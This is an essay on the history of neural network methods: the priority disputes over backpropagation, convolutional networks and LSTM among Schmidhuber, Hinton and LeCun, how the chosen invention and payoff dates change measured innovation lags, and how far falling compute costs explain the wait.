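In 2017, Eric Martin and Chris Cundy showed how to train recurrent networks by merging many pairs of steps at once, then merging the results, and so on. This lets a chip process 1,024 steps in ten rounds instead of 1,024.

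The approach spread after Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba in December 2023. They proved that in a simple case their layer reduces to *h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ × *x*ₜ, where *h* is the state and *g* is a learned gate. This is the gating equation with tied gates, as in the GRU. Other designs store a matrix instead of a single number per cell, and write to it by adding the product of two vectors, a "key" and a "value". Schmidhuber described this kind of memory in March 1991. Maier points to a 2021 paper that proved it equivalent to a simplified form of attention.

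Several recent models with published designs use such layers, usually mixed with ordinary attention:

- Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, and Qwen3.5 (February 2026) kept that arrangement. Gated DeltaNet multiplies its matrix memory by a learned forget gate, and corrects what it has stored under a key with a version of Widrow and Hoff's learning rule from 1960.
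- Moonshot's Kimi Linear (October 2025) has the same three-to-one ratio, with a separate forget gate for each channel of the memory.
- IBM's Granite 4.0 (October 2025) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) combine attention with layers from Mamba's successor, Mamba-2.

Not every developer has moved in this direction. MiniMax used a linear recurrence with fixed decay in an earlier model, but returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025 after finding weaknesses in complex reasoning. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell what they use.

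The research papers acknowledge the older work. Gu and Dao cite both LSTM and the GRU, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Griffin paper names them as the motivation for its gates. But credit for the forget gate often goes to the wrong paper. When Songlin Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that linear attention needs a forget gate, they cited the 1997 LSTM paper, among others, although the 1997 cell did not have one. Product announcements are further removed from the original work. Alibaba's announcement credits Gated DeltaNet, and a reader would have to follow the references from there to reach the LSTM.

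### 1991, 1997 or 2000?

Gated recurrence first appeared in 1991, if a German diploma thesis counts as a public document. Hochreiter's thesis contains the additive memory, a learned input gate and a proposal for an output gate, and accepting it is consistent with accepting Linnainmaa's Finnish thesis. If the thesis doesn't count, the date is 1995, when the first LSTM report appeared, or 1997 if only a journal paper counts. If learned forgetting is essential, the date is 1999.

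The best date for the working demonstration is 1997, although the revised December 1996 report already described experiments with the two-gate cell. The 1991 runs carried one piece of information across 100 steps, but with a hand-set training schedule and without the full module. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote that the simpler approach worked only on certain simple problems.

LSTM took its usable form between 2000 and 2005. The forget gate, added in 2000, made the method suitable for continuous data, and the full backward pass, published in 2005, gave other programmers a version they could check. The case for 2005 is stronger because Greff and colleagues found that version to be the most commonly used ten years later. Much of the evidence that outsiders could get good results with it came later. Graves, who obtained many of the early successes in speech and handwriting, had been Schmidhuber's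 student, and Google's speech researchers published their large LSTM models only in 2014, about a year before the technique reached mass-market speech products.

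## Who claims priority, and by what rule?

The people in this dispute agree on most of the dates. Hinton accepts that others had backpropagation before his group did, LeCun's group credited Fukushima in its 1998 paper, and Schmidhuber accepts that Rumelhart's group showed in 1986 what backpropagation could do in a network. They disagree about which achievement makes someone the inventor.

Different rules give credit for a method to whoever published it first, whoever made it work, or whoever got other people to use it. Yuxi Liu, in an essay on the history of backpropagation, calls being first "priority" and causing later use "paternity". Liu credits Linnainmaa with only priority, Rumelhart with only paternity, and Werbos with both. Liu adds that credit in science usually goes to the last person to reinvent something, because once a paper is popular enough, nobody needs to reinvent what it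 describes.

Both of Liu's claims for Werbos, priority and paternity, are doubtful. Liu dates Werbos's priority from 1971, when Werbos had published nothing and Linnainmaa's thesis was already a year old. The paternity claim depends on network researchers having taken up the method after Werbos's 1982 paper, but most of them learned it from Rumelhart's group, which had not learned it from Werbos.

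Paternity is also harder to establish than priority, because it requires knowing who learned from whom and what would have happened without a given contribution. Parker and LeCun both had versions of backpropagation by 1985. If Rumelhart's group had published nothing, the method would probably still have reached network researchers within a few years, so the group may have brought it to them only a few years sooner.

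### Schmidhuber's case for dated publications

Schmidhuber stated his rule in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (2015), a response to "Deep learning", a review that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton published in *Nature* that year. He argues that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and the populariser only for popularising it. In his view, people who unknowingly reinvent a method have done nothing wrong, but they must acknowledge the earlier work once they learn of it. He takes this standard from mathematics, where authors who prove a new theorem with a technique similar to someone else's must make the similarity very clear.

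One advantage of this rule is that anyone can check the date on a document. The people who judge influence are mostly those who were influenced, and they tend to know the work of prominent English-speaking laboratories better than work like Linnainmaa's thesis, written in Finnish, or Hochreiter's, written in German. People who follow the rule can also still credit Rumelhart's group with making backpropagation popular.

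Schmidhuber's critique makes nine complaints about the review. One is that it never mentions Alexey Ivakhnenko, a Ukrainian researcher who, with Valentin Lapa, published a working method for training networks with many layers in 1965. The method added layers one at a time, fitted each by regression, and used separate data to decide which units to remove. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. Schmidhuber also objects that the review cites its authors' own papers on backpropagation and a few others, including Werbos's thesis, but not Kelley, Bryson or Linnainmaa. He also complains that it traces the revival of deep networks to a group that included its three authors and ignores similar work by his own laboratory in the early 1990s.

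The review was nine pages long, compared with 33 for Schmidhuber's survey of the field the same year, and had to leave people out. It states that several groups independently discovered backpropagation in the 1970s and 1980s, which is true but omits the work of the 1960s and Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis. Lack of space is a reasonable excuse for some of the omissions, but less so for Linnainmaa's, since citing him would have taken only one more reference.

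The Honda Foundation gave its 2019 prize to Hinton for pioneering research in deep learning, and its press release credited him with inventing backpropagation, among other things. Schmidhuber responded in 2020 with a 6,300-word critique. According to Synced, he called six attributions false or misleading and suggested that Hinton's best-known papers had caused some of them by leaving out earlier work. This is his most persuasive argument, because a committee that learns the history from famous papers will credit the people who wrote them with earlier work that the papers didn't cite.

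He responded much more harshly to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which went to John Hopfield and Hinton. In March 2025 he called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a reply to *IAIFI Research Panel*, an announcement on a machine-learning mailing list. He wrote that the two men had republished methods that Ivakhnenko and Amari developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He allowed that this might have been unintentional at first, but argued that it became deliberate when their later surveys still did not credit the original work.

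That charge needs more evidence than the complaint about Honda. A missing citation doesn't show that the author had read the earlier work and recognised it as the same method. Under Schmidhuber's rule, someone who unknowingly reinvents a method is not at fault, so the accusation depends on what Hopfield and Hinton knew when they wrote the later surveys, which publication dates can't establish.

In 2025 and 2026 Schmidhuber turned to his own laboratory's work. His 2025 timeline of residual learning starts from the fact that a paper on the subject had become the most cited scientific article of the century. In *Munich 1991*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2026) list the Munich group's publications from March to August 1991 and connect them to transformers (the attention-based networks behind current language models), pre-training and several other present-day techniques. David Ha, of the Tokyo company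 Sakana AI, writes in the preface that the group published "virtually every core building block" of today's language models in those few months. Maier accepts much of this lineage and endorses the distinction between inventor and populariser, but objects that having an idea in a 1991 report is not the same as making it work at today's scale. In the 2025 revision of his *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), Schmidhuber concedes that he may seem to have a conflict of interest, and leaves later historians to judge whether he is biased.

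### What Hinton, Rumelhart and LeCun replied

Hinton replied on Reddit to the Honda critique. Synced quotes him as saying that Rumelhart invented backpropagation independently, long after people in other fields had done so. He admitted that his group had failed to cite earlier inventors because it did not know the history when it first published. He claimed credit for clearly demonstrating that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which he said made it popular. He wrote that press reports that he had invented the method were "completely wrong", and that this was a rare case of an academic feeling he had received too much credit.

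Hinton's statement concedes the main factual point and leaves him with a claim that the family-tree experiment supports. He is less fair to his co-authors when he calls himself "the person" who demonstrated this, since Rumelhart had the method before Hinton did and Ronald Williams was also a co-author. The statement came 34 years after their paper. Schmidhuber's rule requires a correction but sets no deadline, so whether a Reddit post in 2020 satisfied it is a matter of opinion.

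Rumelhart thought that several people had discovered backpropagation independently. The 1986 *Nature* paper notes that Parker and LeCun had found variants of it. Liu reports that Rumelhart freely admitted not citing older work, and explained that it was too obscure. If several people find a method independently, as Merton's theory predicts, it may be a mistake to look for a single inventor. But this is a better defence against the charge of copying than against that of failing to correct the record, because Linnainmaa's work is no longer obscure.

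Schmidhuber accused LeCun of assembling old ideas without credit in a 2022 paper that proposed a design for machines that plan and reason. LeCun told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber seems to think anyone with "the germ of an idea" should get all the credit for what comes after. LeCun rejects that rule and describes a chain of contributions, in which someone has an idea and tries it on toy problems, someone else makes it work at scale on real ones, and others put it into products. He said the hard part often begins only when people try to make the idea work. He added that every theoretical statement in science can be written as *f*(*x*) = 0, so a statement can be general enough to cover a later discovery without contributing to it.

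Schmidhuber replied, also in Analytics India Magazine, that priority disputes in science are settled by facts such as the dates on publications and patents. He argued that one person can be right when a hundred others are wrong, and that it does not matter that LeCun has posted far more tweets. He also pointed out that Einstein did not build GPS, which relies on his theories.

LeCun's objection misdescribes the rule Schmidhuber stated in 2015, which explicitly gives popularisers their own credit. It also applies poorly to Linnainmaa, whose thesis contained a complete algorithm and a computer program, not just the germ of an idea. It applies better to some of Schmidhuber's descriptions of his own group's work. *Munich 1991* calls a network of March 1991 "the first kind of Transformer", which gives an early relative the name of a system that other people built 26 years later. The GPS comparison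 counts against this label, because Einstein gets credit for relativity, not for an early version of GPS.

### Amari, Fukushima and the prize committees

Schmidhuber also argues for people outside his own laboratory, above all Fukushima and Amari. He argues that Fukushima's neocognitron had everything but backpropagation in 1979, ten years before LeCun's first convolutional networks. He credits Amari with training a multilayer network by gradient descent in 1967 and with describing a recurrent network that learned to store and recall patterns in 1972, ten years before Hopfield published the network now named after him. Hopfield's main addition was an energy function, a single number that never rises as the network runs. The energy function explains why the network settles into a stored pattern, and it connected the subject to the physics of magnets.

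Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) makes the same case for both men, calling Fukushima the original architect of convolutional networks and Amari the true pioneer of Hopfield networks. The company published it to mark Schmidhuber's appointment as its chief scientific adviser in September 2026, so it is better read as a restatement of his view than as independent support.

The Nobel committee was more careful about backpropagation than its critics suggest. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), it describes Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams as having "reinvented" a scheme that others had already applied to related problems, and cites Linnainmaa and Werbos. It considers it more important that the three trained networks with a hidden layer to do tasks that are impossible without one. The committee thus valued making the method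 work over publishing it first, and gave that as its reason. It traced convolutional networks to Fukushima but credited LeCun and Bengio with advancing them, and it credited LSTM to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper. Its treatment of Amari is harder to defend. His 1972 paper appears only in the reference list, as one of six works cited for a single sentence, and the text never mentions Ivakhnenko.

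The committee applied different rules to different methods, crediting Hinton for backpropagation because he helped to make it work and for the Boltzmann machine because he helped to invent it. In its press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Academy credited him with inventing a method that finds properties in data by itself, which is the Boltzmann machine. The background document describes this machine as initially of limited use in practice.

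Several critics nevertheless treated the award as a prize for backpropagation. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (2024), Stephen Grossberg, whom Werbos had once asked to vouch for his idea, wrote that Amari, Werbos and Parker had the method before Hinton. One reply to Grossberg was that the prize had been for the Boltzmann machine. Marcus's *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* presents the argument that Werbos marketed his work badly, but that marketing does not confer priority. Newton, for example, kept the credit for his discoveries even though Voltaire made them known in continental Europe.

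Other committees have divided credit for the same methods differently. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for conceptual and engineering breakthroughs that made deep networks a critical part of computing. The Franklin Institute gave Fukushima its 2021 Bower Award for inventing the first deep convolutional network. In 1995 the IEEE gave Werbos a pioneer award for discovering backpropagation. These decisions are compatible, because a committee can honour either an invention or its development, but a reader who knew of only one would get the wrong idea of who did what.

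### The winner under each rule

| Method | First to publish | First to make it work | Caused others to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa (1970), or Kelley (1960) if a less general form counts | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985–86), or Werbos (1974) if a forecasting model counts | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) |
| Convolutional networks | Fukushima (1979) | Fukushima (1979–80), or Waibel (1987) or LeCun (1989) if backpropagation is required | LeCun and colleagues (1989–98), then Krizhevsky and colleagues (2012) |
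| Gated recurrence | Hochreiter (1991) | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), with Gers (2000) and Graves (2005) |

Changing the rule gives credit for backpropagation and convolutional networks to different people in different countries, but credit for gated recurrence stays within one group. Schmidhuber can therefore insist on first publication without losing credit for gated recurrence, the case closest to him, while LeCun and Hinton benefit most from a rule that credits whoever made a method work. This doesn't make any of the rules wrong, but it is a reason to check whether each man keeps to his rule when it works against him.

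Schmidhuber often does. He calls Ivakhnenko the father of deep learning, although Sakana AI gives Schmidhuber himself the similar title of father of modern AI. However, he is less consistent about how closely an early method must resemble the later one. Three cases test this:

- **Shared weights with backpropagation.** Schmidhuber credits Waibel with combining them, although the T and C example came a year earlier. By date alone, the credit should go to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, a group that he usually says has had too much of it. Excluding their example because it had only one layer of shared filters would be a stricter test than he applies elsewhere.
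- **Recursive self-improvement.** This means systems that improve their own ability to learn. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" from such systems in 1966. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, calls Good's remarks informal and speculative, and claims the first concrete algorithms for his own thesis of 1987. Requiring a concrete algorithm is reasonable, and it is much the same standard that LeCun asks for when he says that the germ of an idea is not enough.
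- **Residual connections.** Liu finds them in a diagram in Rosenblatt's 1962 book, 29 years before Hochreiter's thesis. One can exclude Rosenblatt on the ground that he did not use them to carry an error signal back through many layers. But then the purpose of a connection matters as well as its form, and Hochreiter's purpose was to carry a signal through time in a recurrent network rather than through the layers of an image network.

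LeCun has a similar problem. The *Nature* review, on which he was first author, cites his 1985 procedure as one of the independent discoveries of backpropagation but leaves out Linnainmaa's method, even though few people used LeCun's procedure and it was further from the modern method. If LeCun's early version deserves a citation, so does Linnainmaa's. Hinton's 2020 statement is easier to defend, because he says he did not invent backpropagation and claims only to have demonstrated it.

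### What the dispute is worth to someone who needs a date

Arguments over credit help with dating because they make people search for old documents. Claimants want to find the earliest one, and their rivals want to point out what it lacks. Linnainmaa's and Hochreiter's theses are well known today partly because Schmidhuber has cited them persistently. If a document contains the core idea, the idea first appeared no later than that document's date, but it could have appeared earlier. People search hardest on behalf of claimants who have active supporters, and Ostrovskii, who apparently used the reverse method in about 1965, has had few.

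Most of the heated argument in the dispute has no bearing on dates. Whether Hinton should have known about Linnainmaa's thesis affects Hinton's reputation, but not the thesis's date of 1970. Choosing between 1960 and 1970 for backpropagation requires reading what Kelley and Linnainmaa wrote, and profiles of prizewinners are a poor substitute. For instance, Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* dates LeCun's groundwork for convolutional networks to the mid-1980s, several years after the neocognitron and several years before his own first convolutional network.

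Priority matters to anyone who wants to explain a delay. Between 1970 and 1986, a general form of backpropagation was in print, but hardly anyone who trained networks knew of it. Those years count toward the delay if it is measured from first publication, but a faster computer would not have helped a researcher who had never heard of the method.

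## How much do measured lags change with the chosen date?

Backpropagation took 42 years to succeed at large scale if we count from Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis to the ImageNet contest of 2012, but 23 years if we start in 1989, when outsiders were using it as a standard tool. Several writers have measured such delays, in AI and in technology generally, and their results depend heavily on the start and end dates they choose.

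### Published measurements

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross listed six well-publicised advances in AI. For each, he counted the years since the main algorithm was proposed and the years since the key data set became available.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age of algorithm (years) | Data set | Age of data set (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles | 3 |
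| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and others | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 games | 2 |
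| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that these advances had been held back by a lack of data rather than a lack of algorithms. His row for convolutional networks starts in 1989, the year of LeCun's first ones. Starting with Fukushima in 1979 would raise the average age of the algorithms to 19.8 years, while starting with LeNet-5 in 1998 would lower it to 16.7 and starting with Krizhevsky's GPU code in 2012 would lower it to 14.3. Changing one disputed date out of six can therefore move the average by five and a half years, but even at 14.3 years the algorithms are on average more than five times as old as the data.

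A bigger problem is that Wissner-Gross dated algorithms and data sets by different rules. In five of the six rows the successful program used a "variant" of the algorithm, but he counted from the original. For Watson's documents he counted from an update made the year before, although Wikipedia opened in 2001 and Project Gutenberg in 1971. Changing three entries removes most of the difference between the two averages. If we date GoogLeNet and the Atari program by the versions used, from 2014 and 2013, the algorithm average falls to 10.5 years. If we date Watson's data from the start of Project Gutenberg, the data average rises to 9.2. The 1971 date is extreme, because the collection then held hardly any text, but dating GoogLeNet from a network that read digits of 16×16 pixels is also questionable.

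*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) blames unsuitable hardware for the "lost decades" of neural networks. The essay gives three dates for backpropagation (1963, 1976 and 1988) and two for convolutional networks (1982, and 1989 for the version trained by backpropagation). It puts the wait at three decades in one place and four in another. Three decades matches the gap between the 1982 paper and the 2012 contest, and four matches the gap of about 40 years between 1963 and the early 2000s, when researchers began to train networks on graphics chips. With 2012 as the end point, Hooker's five dates give waits of 23 to 49 years.

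Some of those dates are also doubtful. The 1976 date comes from Linnainmaa's English paper, published six years after his thesis, and 1988 is apparently when the 1986 *Nature* paper was reprinted. The 1963 reference seems to be a paper by Karl Steinbuch and U. A. W. Piske on "learning matrices", an early kind of associative memory. Histories of backpropagation do not usually include this paper. The four decades could instead start with Kelley's 1960 paper, but not with Linnainmaa's thesis, which was only about 30 years old in the early 2000s.

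People who study innovation in general met the same problem much earlier. In the mid-1960s, the US Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced 20 weapons systems back to the research behind them. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the project looked only at the 20 years before each technology. TRACES, which the National Science Foundation began in 1967, had no such limit. It found that 75–80% of the research done without a practical goal took place 15–20 years before the innovations appeared. The projects also covered different kinds of innovation and classified research differently, so the time limit is not the only reason their findings differed.

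For a follow-up published in 1973, the foundation paid Battelle's laboratories in Columbus, Ohio, to reconstruct the histories of ten innovations. Battelle's researchers listed the significant events in each history and marked as "decisive" those that gave the innovation a major and essential push. Kostoff (1995) reviewed this study and its predecessors in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*. Across the histories, research with a practical goal peaked about a decade before the innovation, and research without one about three decades before. Kostoff adds that finding the original critical work may mean going back eight or nine decades. One innovation could therefore have a lag of 10, 30 or 90 years, depending on which event the lag is measured from.

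The end point varies just as much between studies. A table in *How Is Science Done?* gives years of conception and realization for 18 innovations. The intervals average 19 years and range from one month for medical X-rays to 56 years for photography. In 2015 the UK Energy Research Centre reviewed 14 innovations and found an average of 39 years, according to The Mind Works' *It takes long from invention to commercialization*, but that review counted until the product was in widespread commercial use. The two lists contain different innovations, so the end point explains only part of the 20-year difference. For photocopying, the table gives 15 years, from 1935 to 1950, by which time the first commercial machine was on sale. Counting until 1959, when Xerox launched the copier that made it a mass product, would make the interval 24 years.

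A study's design can also limit the lags it finds. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, counted mainly academic research from the fifteen years before each innovation, so very long lags could hardly appear. Mansfield also asked companies how much longer their innovations would have taken without the academic research. For the innovations that depended on it most, the estimated delay averaged at least nine years. This method does not require an invention date, but it relies on executives' guesses about a hypothetical.

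### Lags for the three methods

The table below uses the dates from the earlier sections. The main success is 2012 for backpropagation and convolutional networks, when Krizhevsky's network won the ImageNet contest, and 2015 for gated recurrence, when LSTMs reached mass-market speech products. The last column uses an earlier success, which is 1996 for the first two methods, when American banks began to read cheques with a convolutional network from LeCun's group, and 2009 for gated recurrence, when an LSTM won three handwriting contests.

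| Method | Event taken as the invention | Year | Lag to main payoff (years) | Lag to earlier payoff (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | First appearance | 1970 | 42 | 26 |
| | Working demonstration in a network | 1986 | 26 | 10 |
| | Usable recipe, latest date | 1989 | 23 | 7 |
| Convolutional networks | First appearance and demonstration | 1979 | 33 | 17 |
| | Demonstration on images with backpropagation | 1989 | 23 | 7 |
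| | Usable recipe | 1998 | 14 | −2 |
| | Usable recipe, including fast GPU code | 2012 | 0 | −16 |
| Gated recurrence | First appearance | 1991 | 24 | 18 |
| | Working demonstration | 1997 | 18 | 12 |
| | Forget gate added | 2000 | 15 | 9 |
| | Standard training procedure | 2005 | 10 | 4 |

The average lag between first appearance and main payoff for the three methods is 33 years, but it falls to 11 when measured from the latest date listed for each. The choice of date also changes which method has the shortest lag, from gated recurrence when counting from first appearance to convolutional networks when counting from the latest date. Using Kelley's paper instead of Linnainmaa's thesis as the starting point would add ten years to the longest lag in the table.

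The main payoffs all fall within three years of each other, so the lags in that column mostly reflect how old each method was when deep learning took off. Methods invented later have shorter lags. This makes it more likely that all the methods succeeded because of a shared change, such as faster computers, larger data sets or a shift in what researchers thought worth trying. The three lags are also not independent measurements, because Krizhevsky's network was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation and therefore sets the end date for both methods.

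Some methods were also delayed because they depended on others. The ImageNet contest came 33 years after the neocognitron, and part of the delay in the first ten years was that backpropagation had not yet reached people who worked on images. Attributing the full 33 years to slow computers ignores this other cause.

### Moving the payoff

Neural networks were useful on a large scale before the 2012 contest, since a system that reads millions of cheques a day is a mass product by any ordinary standard. If the payoff is dated to 1996 instead of 2012, convolutional networks trained by backpropagation took seven years to go from demonstration to mass use, not 23. The change shortens every lag for backpropagation by 16 years, almost as much as the 19 years removed by moving the invention from 1970 to 1989. The choice of payoff matters less for gated recurrence, because the 2009 contests came only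 six years before the speech products.

Two of the lags to cheque reading are negative because the inventors' own colleagues built the cheque reader and did not need to wait for published instructions that outsiders could follow. A lag from usable instructions to a successful application only makes sense if the people who built the application worked from those instructions.

Choosing an end date for the lag also means choosing a task. By 1996, convolutional networks had quickly succeeded at reading cheques, which required them to recognise small black-and-white characters. They took much longer, until 2012, to succeed at the harder ImageNet task of sorting large colour photographs into 1,000 categories. Both measurements are correct, so it is misleading to say that the method "did not work" before 2012 without naming a task.

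Popular timelines often blur these distinctions. Flagship Pioneering's *A Timeline of Deep Learning* dates LeCun's system for reading numbers on cheques to 1990, several years before banks used one, and says that deep learning took off in 2012. TechTarget's *The history of artificial intelligence* says that LeCun, Bengio and Patrick Haffner demonstrated convolutional networks in 1989. They are three of the 1998 LeNet-5 paper's four authors, so the entry seems to combine their names with the date of an earlier paper. Measuring the lag from 1998 instead of 1989 would make it nine years shorter.

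Another approach is to date the payoff to when many researchers adopted a method. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of researchers' careers in machine learning, treats 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning. LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference on the subject that year. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) covers 4,656 natural science papers that used deep learning. The earliest is from 2009, and the number rose every year from 2012. A payoff date of 2012 or 2013 is therefore reasonably secure for deep learning as a whole. It may not be right for each component, because scientists who adopted deep learning in those years took up several methods together.

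### Three sources of bias

Historians look up invention dates only for methods that succeeded. Kostoff explains that evaluators usually trace successes backward because the information is easier to get, and because the studies' sponsors have little interest in research that may have gone nowhere. This approach also leaves out methods that will succeed later, which makes the average lag too short. Suppose five methods invented in 1970 succeed after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 years. A historian writing in 2000 sees only the first three and finds an average lag of about 12 years, while the average for all five is 27.

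Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help networks deal with rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that most researchers use. If they become important in 2040, historians will record a lag of 23 years and may blame the hardware, but if they never do, they will not appear in any table of lags. This omission matters for any argument about causes, because we cannot tell from successes alone how often a method had plenty of compute and still failed.

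Hindsight, by contrast, makes lags longer. During priority disputes, people reread old documents and recognise passages that meant something else to the original readers, so the accepted first appearance can move earlier but hardly ever later. People have searched harder for precursors of older and more famous methods, which may explain part of the difference between the 42-year lag for backpropagation and the 24-year lag for gated recurrence. A strict test for the core idea limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because the people applying the test already know what the idea became.

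The third bias affects the usable recipe, because "usable" can come to include having enough compute. If someone argues that convolutional networks became usable only in 2012, when GPU code made training fast enough, the lag is zero because it is counted from after the compute obstacle was removed. A zero lag therefore doesn't show that compute had not been an obstacle. Citing the 2012 date as proof that compute had been the obstacle would also be circular, because the date was chosen for that reason.

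We can avoid this circularity by judging the recipe separately from the machine. The question is then whether someone who read the LeNet-5 paper in 1998 could have got good results on photographs, given unlimited computing power and enough labelled examples. The answer is not obvious, because Krizhevsky's network also used newer techniques, such as switching off random units during training, but researchers can test it by running old recipes on modern machines. The 1989 date for backpropagation has a milder form of the same circularity, since it rests on good results on tasks small enough for the computers of the time.

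### Citations as a clock

A formula might remove some of this judgement. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed one for papers that attract little notice for years and then become widely cited. Let *c*ₜ be the number of citations a paper receives in year *t* after publication, and let *m* be the year in which that number peaks. Draw a straight line from the count in year 0 to the count in year *m*, and call its height ℓₜ. The "beauty coefficient" adds up how far the paper falls short of the line:

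*B* = Σₜ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ), for *t* from 0 to *m*

Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 10 citations in years 0 to 5. The line runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so *B* = 2 + 4 + 6 + 7 = 19. A paper whose citations grew along the line would score 0. The awakening year is the year when the paper is furthest below the line, here year 4, just before the jump.

Ke and colleagues applied the measure to 22 million papers and found a continuous range of scores, with no natural boundary between sleeping papers and ordinary ones. *Delayed Recognition*, a study of papers that are cited together, points out that listing sleeping papers still requires choosing a cut-off. Of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own subject. Linnainmaa's analysis of rounding errors similarly became important in another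 field, to people who train neural networks.

The awakening year could serve as the payoff date, but it can differ greatly from the year a method came into use. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points has one of the highest scores, and its awakening year under the formula is 2002. The paper is an origin of principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data. The statistician Harold Hotelling developed the method independently in 1933, and people had used it widely for decades before they began to cite Pearson in large numbers. The late citations reflect renewed interest in the method's origin or a change in citing habits. Papers that become famous through a priority dispute could show a similar late rise in citations.

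The awakening year also changes as new citations arrive, because the line runs to the highest count so far. If a paper's citations grow by 30% a year, its awakening falls at age 18 when measured 25 years after publication, but at age 27 when measured ten years later. This is a serious weakness for papers on neural networks because interest in the field grew so quickly. Ke and colleagues used data that ended in 2011, a year before the ImageNet result, so their calculations could not include the citations that followed.

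*SciSciNet*, a newer public database for research on science, includes beauty coefficients and awakening years for about 52.7 million journal articles. One could look up Linnainmaa's 1976 paper or the 1997 LSTM paper there, but not the two student theses that supply the earliest dates for backpropagation and gated recurrence. The calculation counts only citations from one journal article to another, so it misses citations to and from conference proceedings, where much of the work on neural networks appears. The formula measures time from the chosen paper's publication, so it cannot be used to decide between 1970, 1976 and 1986 for backpropagation.

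University of Chicago's *New model reveals forgotten influencers and sleeping beauties* describes another way to trace influence, a model that measures how far a paper's language spreads into later papers. Discoveries that crossed between disciplines tended to receive fewer citations than their effect on later wording would suggest. If that holds for backpropagation, whose early versions came from control theory and numerical analysis, citations would understate what those fields contributed. But similar wording can arise without any contact, so this method is poor at separating influence from rediscovery.

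Wording is more useful for dating the payoff. *Citations Are Late* (2026) analyses 35,265 computer vision papers from 2010 to 2019. Over that period, the share that relied on hand-designed image features fell from 45% to 1%, while the share that used deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79%. Signs that authors were disputing the need for hand-designed features passed the study's threshold early in 2013, and two other signals passed it in the first half of 2014. The citation index used for comparison could not detect the change until the end of 2017. The same dispute eventually appeared in a comparison group of papers on data sets and geometry, so the signals were not specific to the papers under study. The collection starts in 2010, so it could not have revealed an earlier payoff such as cheque reading.

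## Was a shortage of compute the reason for the wait?

A shortage of compute can explain the wait for a payoff only until the necessary compute became affordable. To test the explanation, one can estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP) the successful system needed, find the year when that much compute became affordable, and compare that year with the invention date. If the payoff came much later than the compute became affordable, something else must have held the method back.

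Passing this test does not prove that a shortage of compute caused the wait. Before the necessary compute became affordable, the lack of it was enough to keep a method from succeeding, but other obstacles may have been enough too. For example, even with a fast computer in 1979, Fukushima would not have had a million labelled photographs.

### How fast did computing become cheaper?

If a dollar buys ten times as much compute every five years, the amount it buys grew by a factor of 10^(33/5), or about 4 million, in the 33 years from the neocognitron to the 2012 ImageNet contest. In the 14 years from the LeNet-5 paper to the contest, it grew by a factor of 10^(14/5), or about 630. Nobody in 1979 could have compensated for a factor of 4 million by spending more. A factor of 630 is also large, but a rich company could have covered much of it by buying more machines and running them for longer.

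Measured rates are close to this assumption. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) found that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, which is tenfold every 5.3 years. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts) used Nordhaus's charts and found a faster rate for the 1980s and 1990s, tenfold about every four years. The table gives the growth in compute per dollar under each rate.

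| Rate | 1998–2012 | 1989–2012 | 1979–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 4 years | 3,200 | 560,000 | 180 million |
| Tenfold every 5 years | 630 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 55% a year | 460 | 24,000 | 1.9 million |

The rate matters more over a long lag. Changing it from five years to four multiplies the factor for 1998 by 5 and the factor for 1979 by 45. The rate also depends on how one measures a computer's performance. Nordhaus's later study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, put the total improvement since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard.

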